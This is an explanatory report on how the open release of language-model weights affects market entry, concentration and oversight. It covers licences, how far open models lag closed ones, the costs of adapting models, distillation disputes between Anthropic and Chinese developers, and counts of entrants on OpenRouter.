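# How open release of capable language models affects entry, market concentration and oversight

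## What is released when a language model is made public?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set during training, of which the largest models have trillions. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, change it or build a competing product on it. Whether to publish weights is a continuing dispute in AI policy. Supporters expect publication to increase competition and leave less power in the hands of a few firms. Critics answer that a developer cannot supervise a model once it is on thousands of other people's computers.

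Both arguments depend on what an outsider receives, which is easiest to understand from how companies make and sell a model.

### How a model is made and sold

A developer, meaning a company or group that trains a model, starts with one very large training run. Software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few organisations can pay for it. It produces a base model, which the developer or anyone else with the weights can train further to make other models.

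The usual form of further training is fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model, for example, to follow instructions or draft contracts. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training run. It changes the weights, so the result is a new model, called a derivative. Further training can also be extensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, was made by giving the older Kimi K3 much heavier additional training, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the announcement by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

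A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. This doesn't require the original model's weights, so developers can distill closed models using answers bought through a paid service. Someone who has the weights can do it more thoroughly, because they can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word as well as the word it picks.

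Publishing the weights gives away the result of the training run, but whoever runs the model still has to pay for the computing time each request uses. Sellers who run the model for customers charge by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or part of one. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded Moonshot's launch price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

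### Open weights, open source and paid access

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or licenses. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back. The developer can log exchanges, refuse requests, change the model at short notice or shut it down, and decide whether customers may fine-tune it. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way.

Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, offline if they like, using data they would not send to another company. They can also fine-tune it for work the developer never considered, examine its inner workings, or train away the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight. He reserves "open source"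 for models released with their training data and code as well, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo family, which he helped to build. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much of their training data is public but the rest is withheld.

The distinction matters more for research than for business. A company that wants to sell a legal assistant can manage with the weights alone. A researcher studying why a model gives a certain answer may need the training data, and anyone who wants to rebuild the model from scratch needs nearly everything. Developers rarely release that much. Most of what the press calls open-source AI is open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

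Released models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek and Alibaba have mostly used standard permissive licences, which let anyone modify and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, its open-weight release of October 2026, are more restrictive. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products must display "Built with Muse", a company making more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement, and every user must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone may safely use those outputs to train another model. It is also hard to say how far the terms bind in practice, since Lambert observes that almost nobody complies with the branding clauses, and the courts have yet to rule on most such terms.

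A licence cannot restore a developer's control over copies of a model it has released. As CSET puts it, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix or withdraw the model for every customer the same day. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies and derivatives keep working. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish based on the evidence it has at the time.

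The download also omits the other parts of the developer's service, such as filters that screen requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it "as a standalone model without system guardrails", in the words of the model card that Lambert quotes. The card advises users to add their own guardrails, but they don't have to.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, because the largest models require owning or renting a data-centre machine. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning about three trillion weights, which is far more than a home computer can handle. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, and Meta and Apple arranged for it to run on two high-end Mac Studio desktops. Mozilla compared the best models for each class of hardware and found that the best one for a single server scored ten index points below the top, while the best one for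 a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below.

### Developers, hosts and application makers

That last restriction has created a market for hosts, companies that run models on their own computers and sell access to them. A host that offers open-weight models doesn't need to have trained any itself. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, listed seven services that offered it: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. OpenRouter mainly passes requests on to other hosts. All seven sell the same model, so they compete on price, speed and reliability.

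Application makers, one layer further up, build products on models. A coding assistant or customer-service bot may run on a model its maker trained, a closed model the maker pays for by the token, or an open-weight model from whichever host is cheapest at the time.

One company can occupy all three layers. Amazon trained Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon also hosts Ergo on its Bedrock service and offers it inside Kiro, its programming tool. The weights are also on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so a rival host can offer Ergo the same week. Moonshot instead sold Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for twelve days, from 23 October until it published the weights on 4 November.

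The layers matter because entry can be easy at one and close to impossible at another, and the same goes for concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold a market. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25% each give an index of 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, although there are still four firms. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is four for the even market and just under two for the lopsided one.

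If every application in a market ran on the same open-weight model, served by ten hosts of equal size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would be 1,000 among hosts and 10,000 among developers. The developer might still earn nothing from its monopoly, having given the weights away. A concentration figure for "the AI market" therefore means little unless the reader knows which layer it covers and whether the shares are based on use or revenue.

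### From LLaMA to Ergo

The table lists the main open-weight releases. It follows Lambert's timeline up to August 2026, except for the April 2026 entries, which come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) |
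| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
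| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI (China) |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) |

The early rows are mostly American and French companies. From DeepSeek V3 onwards, the list is mostly Chinese. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one in October 2026 without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Ergo has since narrowed the gap. Developers also build on Chinese models more than any others. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen alone, on a site with more than three million public models.

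### How far behind are open-weight models?

A free model's value to a new entrant and its danger if misused depend on how close it comes to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time. Analysts express this distance as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Comparing models over time requires a common scale, because developers drop old benchmarks as models come to solve them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The usual tool for this is item response theory, which comes from school examinations. In a typical version, a model of capability C is expected to score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the Cs, Ds and as together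 places every model on the same scale, including pairs that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a scale of this kind from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. This lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at launch would have been 52 days if counted from the day Moonshot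 first sold access to it.

The research group Epoch AI averages the lag between open-weight and closed models over time instead of measuring it only on release days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its own capability index and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The result depends on the significance test, because the uncertainty around each score runs to several points. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a higher-scoring closed model if the difference is not significant. If it had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher,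 the average lag would have been six months.

Mozilla instead uses a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its fit puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's slightly wider gap in 2026. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the doubling times are probably its least reliable part.

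The general estimates of the lag fall between about two and six months, though they aren't fully independent because the indexes share many of the same public tests. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

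### Why equal scores can mean unequal models

On some benchmarks, open-weight models no longer trail closed ones. Amazon (2026) published results for its open-weight model Ergo and competitors on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, where the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. Amazon then ran the same models on engineering tasks from its own businesses, which it keeps out of training data. There, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6, leaving both open-weight models well behind the closed leaders. Amazon wrote the private test and its own model came first among the open-weight ones, so I would discount that ordering. The gap to the closed models is more credible because it reflects poorly on Amazon's own model.

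Epoch AI sees the same pattern more widely, with open-weight models tending to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder towards the public tests. This weakens the claim that open models have caught up more than it weakens the claim that they trail by some months. On Amazon's private tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, by 58.6 to 55.3, which is about what a model some months behind the frontier would score.

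Blind votes by users also put open-weight models lower than the benchmarks do. In the mid-November Arena rankings reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Kimi K3 came 22nd and Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th. The ranks exaggerate the difference, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 45 points behind the leader, a version of Google's Gemini 4, which under the usual Elo formula means it would lose about 56 of 100 comparisons between the two. These votes also record which answer people liked, which is a poor guide to whether a model can finish a day's engineering work.

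All the lags above are also biased because they compare published weights with closed models on public sale, and the leading companies don't always sell their best models. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that the true lag may be larger for this reason.

Finally, a business that downloads a model's weights has to arrange hosting, support and security certifications itself or pay a host to do it, whereas closed services usually include them. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, attributes the gap to tooling. The responses somewhat support this explanation, since 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

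## How much cheaper and less risky does a public model make it to build a rival?

The most direct way to build a rival from a released model is to start from its weights. The newcomer skips the original training run and pays only for the further training its product needs. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, took this route in March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team tested candidate base models on their knowledge of code, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. The resulting model, Composer 2, competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for programmers' business.

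A rival can also train on the released model's outputs. Anyone with the weights can generate as many outputs as their hardware allows, and some licences expressly permit training on them. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's terms for R1 do. DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

Published weights reveal a model's architecture too, since nobody can run the model without knowing how its parts fit together. Developers often also publish an account of how they trained it. Kimi K2.5 uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, so an idea from one Chinese company reached an American product through another Chinese company's model. For reinforcement learning, the Cursor team adapted DeepSeek's GRPO, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training strengthens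 the attempts that beat the group's average. Cursor also adopted another team's published correction to a bias in the formula. Reading about other people's failures saves money too. Earlier papers disagreed over whether to ignore attempts that overran the length limit, so the Cursor team tried it at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out.

Finally, newcomers share tools. Cursor's training system runs on PyTorch, which handles the arithmetic of neural networks, and Ray, which spreads work over many machines. Rush thanks the teams behind both in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Most of this software would exist even if nobody published weights, so the saving comes from open software in general. But open software and published weights overlap. Cursor helped write public chip-level code for a set of model dimensions that engineers call the "DeepSeek shapes", and anyone training a model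 with those dimensions can now use it.

### The cost of training and the cost of adapting

Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training at about $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares these estimates with the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

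DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research, trial runs, salaries and chip purchases. A company trying to repeat V3 without knowing which experiments would fail would therefore spend much more. Taboga adds that DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

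DeepSeek then made R1, its reasoning model, by training V3 further. The reinforcement-learning stage cost about $294,000 in computing, roughly 5% of the reported cost of V3's final training run. Because DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, an outsider who knew the training method could have started from the same model.

Small academic projects have adapted models for far less. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, built on Meta's smallest LLaMA model, which has seven billion weights. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand 175 human-written example tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost under $100. When five of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's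 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

That test was lenient, since it consisted mostly of short everyday requests, and the Stanford team warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. The team also couldn't have sold Alpaca, because Meta licensed LLaMA only for research at the time and OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

Two years later, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did something similar for mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions they had selected, with worked reasoning from a Google Gemini model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the score rose from 8 of 30 problems (27%) to 17 (57%), including a gain from a technique that makes the model reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored about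 45%. But on graduate-level science questions, s1 scored 60% and o1-preview 73%.

| Model | Starting point | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | None | Training compute, estimated | About $170 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | None | Final training run, self-reported | $5.576 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | Reinforcement-learning compute | About $294,000 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | Generated data and fine-tuning | Under $600 |
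| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, if a chip rents for $3 an hour | About $20 |

The two projects in the bottom rows cost so little partly because someone else had already paid for every step before the last. The s1 figure also leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of the many questions they collected and discarded. Neither project had to produce something customers would pay for every month.

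Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's public model Kimi K2.5. It trained the model further on a large amount of code, then on programming tasks inside a copy of the Cursor product. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs. Composer 2 scored 73.7 there, well above the 65.1 that Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5 but barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for it. Cursor has an advantage on CursorBench because it wrote the test and trained the model in the same setting, although customers also use the model in that setting.

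The successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights. Cursor sold it for $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, far below the leading closed models' prices. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* also reports that, by Cursor's account, 85% of the computing went into the additional training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original run, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as that run. Cursor still didn't have to repeat Moonshot's research, data collection and failed runs, which the percentages don't include. But adapting a public model into a product that competes with the leading developers' can cost far more than Alpaca or s1 did.

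Training is only one of the costs of building a rival. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, treat whether openness raises or lowers an application maker's profit as an empirical question. Access to the weights makes fine-tuning easier, but the user has to pay to run the model and may also have to handle integration, debugging and maintenance.

### Why the risk falls as well

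Lower costs limit how much a newcomer can lose. A public model also makes a loss less likely, partly because it proves that the result is achievable. Even a closed release reduces the risk somewhat. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, competitors learned that long reasoning before an answer improved results. R1 also gave them a working method and a model to check their own attempts against, so they could skip many of the experiments that DeepSeek left out of its cost figure for V3.

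A public model also makes it cheap to try out an idea. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, and had paid the developers nothing. Airbnb hadn't paid them either, although customised Qwen models were helping it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A start-up can run the same kind of trial before it commits to training a rival to Alibaba or OpenAI, although neither DoorDash nor Airbnb was building one.

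If the further training fails, the newcomer can still build a product on the original model. It also depends less on a supplier that may be a competitor. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 study by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, raises the possibility that established companies will cut off start-ups that threaten them. They can't do this to a start-up that already has its own copy of the model. The protection can be weaker if the start-up relies on another company to run the model. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI, under what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

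The newcomer still depends partly on the original developer, because it will want the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Switching also takes time, and DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

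### An illustrative entry calculation

The effect of cost and risk together is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, apart from the $170 million estimate for Llama. Suppose a new product finds enough customers with probability p. Success is worth V in profit before the cost of development, C, and n companies, including the newcomer, share V equally. The newcomer's expected profit is

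E = pV/n − C

Let p be one half. Training a new model costs $170 million, and success is worth $400 million. Adapting a free model costs $10 million, and success is worth $80 million because the product is narrower. With no rivals, the two plans have the same expected profit:

- Training: 0.5 × 400 − 170 = $30 million
- Adapting: 0.5 × 80 − 10 = $30 million

If no customers come, the company that trained its own model loses $170 million, while the company that adapted a free one loses $10 million, an amount many more investors can afford to lose.

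The cheaper plan is also likely to attract competitors, because every rival can download the same weights. With two firms adapting the model, each expects 0.5 × 40 − 10 = $10 million. With four, each expects nothing, and a fifth would expect to lose money. These figures assume that competition doesn't lower prices. If it also halves the profit to be shared, even two firms would each expect nothing. To keep a profit, a newcomer needs something its rivals can't download, such as its own data or customers.

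Adapting can also serve as a trial for training. Suppose the company first spends $10 million on an adapted product to find out whether customers exist, and trains its own model only if they do. Its expected profit is then

−10 + 0.5 × (400 − 170) = $105 million

This is more than three times the $30 million the company would expect from training straight away, and the most it can lose is $10 million, even if the trial product earns nothing. The calculation overstates the plan's value because it assumes that the trial gives a certain answer and that nobody else takes the market in the meantime. A good free model might also reduce the $400 million that a new one could earn. Still, the calculation shows why free weights can encourage a company to train its own model as well as discourage it.

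Cursor followed roughly this sequence. It built two products on Kimi K2.5, and it announced in *Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### Capability leaks from closed models too

Rivals can also distill closed models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, generating more than 16 million exchanges in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

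Anthropic based the attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It said some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The dispute returned in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and outsiders speculated that it was distilled. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that K3's gains came from original architecture and that it was not a distilled copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses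 China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee joked that distilling Fable 5 and training K3 in the 15 days between the two launches would have been a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

The joke is a good answer to the charge that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but a poor one to the charge that Claude's outputs helped, because fine-tuning on another model's answers can take hours and Anthropic's February allegations concerned earlier Claude models. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence for the distillation claims was lacking. 李 reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations and claimed that many American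 companies had distilled Chinese models, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In September Anthropic further alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude in ten days, and had kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accused DeepSeek of a similar practice. 林 reported that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek had not replied to an inquiry made outside office hours. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

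Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict their supply of chips, so it has a stake in how the evidence is interpreted. The account-level detail still makes large-scale collection of outputs plausible. It is much less certain how much this improved the Chinese models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure the capability gained.

Distillation narrows the difference between open and closed models for a potential entrant but doesn't remove it. An entrant who distills a closed model has to pay for access, breach any terms of service that forbid distillation, and keep replacing accounts that the developer bans. An entrant who downloads published weights gets the whole model at once, usually with permission to build on it.

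### Where copying falls short

Copied answers teach some skills better than others. Taboga explains why long tasks transfer badly. Suppose that at each step a copied model departs from what its teacher would have done with a small probability ε, independently of the other steps. The probability that it follows the teacher for all T steps is (1 − ε)^T, so the probability of at least one departure is

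1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 1%, the probability of at least one departure is about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. If a better copy reduces ε to 0.1%, the probability is still about 63% over 1,000 steps.

A single departure from the teacher's behaviour need not ruin a task, but it may leave the copy in a situation it has never seen, because the copy learned only from situations the teacher reached. The teacher made its own mistakes during reinforcement learning and learned to recover from them. This is consistent with the early successes on competition problems, which take one answer, whereas an afternoon of programming may take hundreds of actions that depend on one another.

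Taboga adds another reason for doubt, which is that closed developers can hide or summarise a model's intermediate reasoning, the most useful material for a copier. But there are ways around both obstacles. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria. With a grader, the new model can train on its own scored attempts and learn to recover from its mistakes. The formula describes pure imitation, so it doesn't apply to this kind of training. Taboga therefore treats the value of distillation as an open question.

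A newcomer that starts from the weights avoids the imitation problem because it gets the whole model, including any recovery behaviour the model has learned, but it also gets the model's weaknesses. The Cursor team tested how much the starting point matters by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. A poor base model would therefore have made Composer 2 worse.

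Researchers disagree about how far later training can lift a model above its base. Some think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, which would raise its average score but not its best result from many attempts. The Cursor team saw both rise, on their own benchmark and on other tasks kept out of training. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, at least in programming, where software can check much of the work. The weaker science results for s1 suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning does less to supply missing knowledge.

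Companies that want to move beyond the base model eventually need a larger one, and then they face the training expense that the public model had spared them. NTIA expected open weights to make the market for applications more competitive but to change little among developers of the most advanced models, who would still need enormous computing capacity. Cursor's plans fit that expectation, since it turned to SpaceXAI to train its larger model. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips.

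## Who has entered the market, and who has been discouraged?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of entrants. It covers the business market, where companies pay by the token, and excludes consumer services such as the ChatGPT app. Most of its data come from OpenRouter, a routing service that lists nearly every model a business can buy this way. The price data start in July 2023 and the usage data in January 2025. Data on how individual firms behave come from Microsoft Azure customer records between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

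### Entry during 2025

| | At the start | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 253 (January 2025) | 651, of which 434 open-weight |
| Developers | 43 (January 2025) | 85, of which 75 open-weight |
| Hosts | 27 (November 2024) | 90 |

Almost all the new developers publish their weights. The number of closed developers has stayed at ten since April 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that new closed entrants face diminishing returns. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis later published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* using only the OpenRouter data, and again found that open-weight entrants drove much of the growth.

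Among new entrants, companies that host models have multiplied fastest. Most closed models have a single seller, usually the developer, and anyone else needs a contract to offer them, whereas any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model. In the thirty days to 6 December 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, but another 137 had only one. Publishing weights therefore allows hosts to compete but doesn't guarantee that they will.

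The totals include everything that ever appeared on OpenRouter, so they can't fall when a company gives up. In the second half of 2026, DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* put OpenRouter's current range at more than 400 models, well below the 651 that had appeared by the previous December. DualEntry is a software vendor and its figure is rounded, but the difference suggests that OpenRouter no longer offers many of the earlier models.

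The developer count also includes companies that only modified somebody else's model, so it overstates the number that trained one from scratch. Some apparent entrants are existing developers that now release models openly. Hugging Face (2026) lists Baidu and MiniMax among the Chinese companies that had previously favoured closed models, and reports that Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

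### Turnover among the leading models

Customers adopt new models quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point during the year.

All three are large companies with closed models, though, so the turnover is better evidence of how insecure the top position is than of a small newcomer's chances. xAI reached first place with Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that was free to use in the coding tool Roo Code. xAI subsidised the model heavily, which few start-ups could afford to do.

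Many new open-weight developers found few users at first. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published around the start of 2026, describes adoption of Zhipu's, MiniMax's and Moonshot's models as quite limited compared with that of Qwen and DeepSeek. This may be out of date for Moonshot, which later released the stronger Kimi K3.

The Azure records help explain why it is easier for a new model to get a trial than a large share of a customer's spending. The proportion of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than assigning different work to different models. So a newcomer that wants substantial revenue has to replace a customer's main model.

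Firms do change their main model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular older models immediately fell steeply. But Azure sold mostly OpenAI models in this period, so the records provide little evidence about how readily firms switch to a different developer.

### What the counts leave out

OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build applications, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Such a small and skewed sample is a serious problem for estimating market shares, but it matters less for counting the models on sale, because a model can be listed on OpenRouter even if most of its customers buy it elsewhere.

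The growth in hosts, from 27 to 90, is harder to interpret. OpenRouter itself was growing fast in 2025, so some of the increase probably came from established hosts joining the marketplace.

OpenRouter doesn't record private use, such as a bank running a downloaded model on its own machines. It also has no record of a researcher who publishes a small model that no host offers. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits thousands of developers on Hugging Face.

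The number of developers depends on which models are counted. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models that its editors consider important, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. That is about three times as many organisations as Demirer and colleagues' 85, although the index covers a later date and models of every kind. Including less prominent models adds many developers but little usage. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that about half the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

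### Why a derivative is not a competitor

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, and the Qwen count had been growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Not every derivative is a rival product, so these figures don't measure how many competitors have entered the market.

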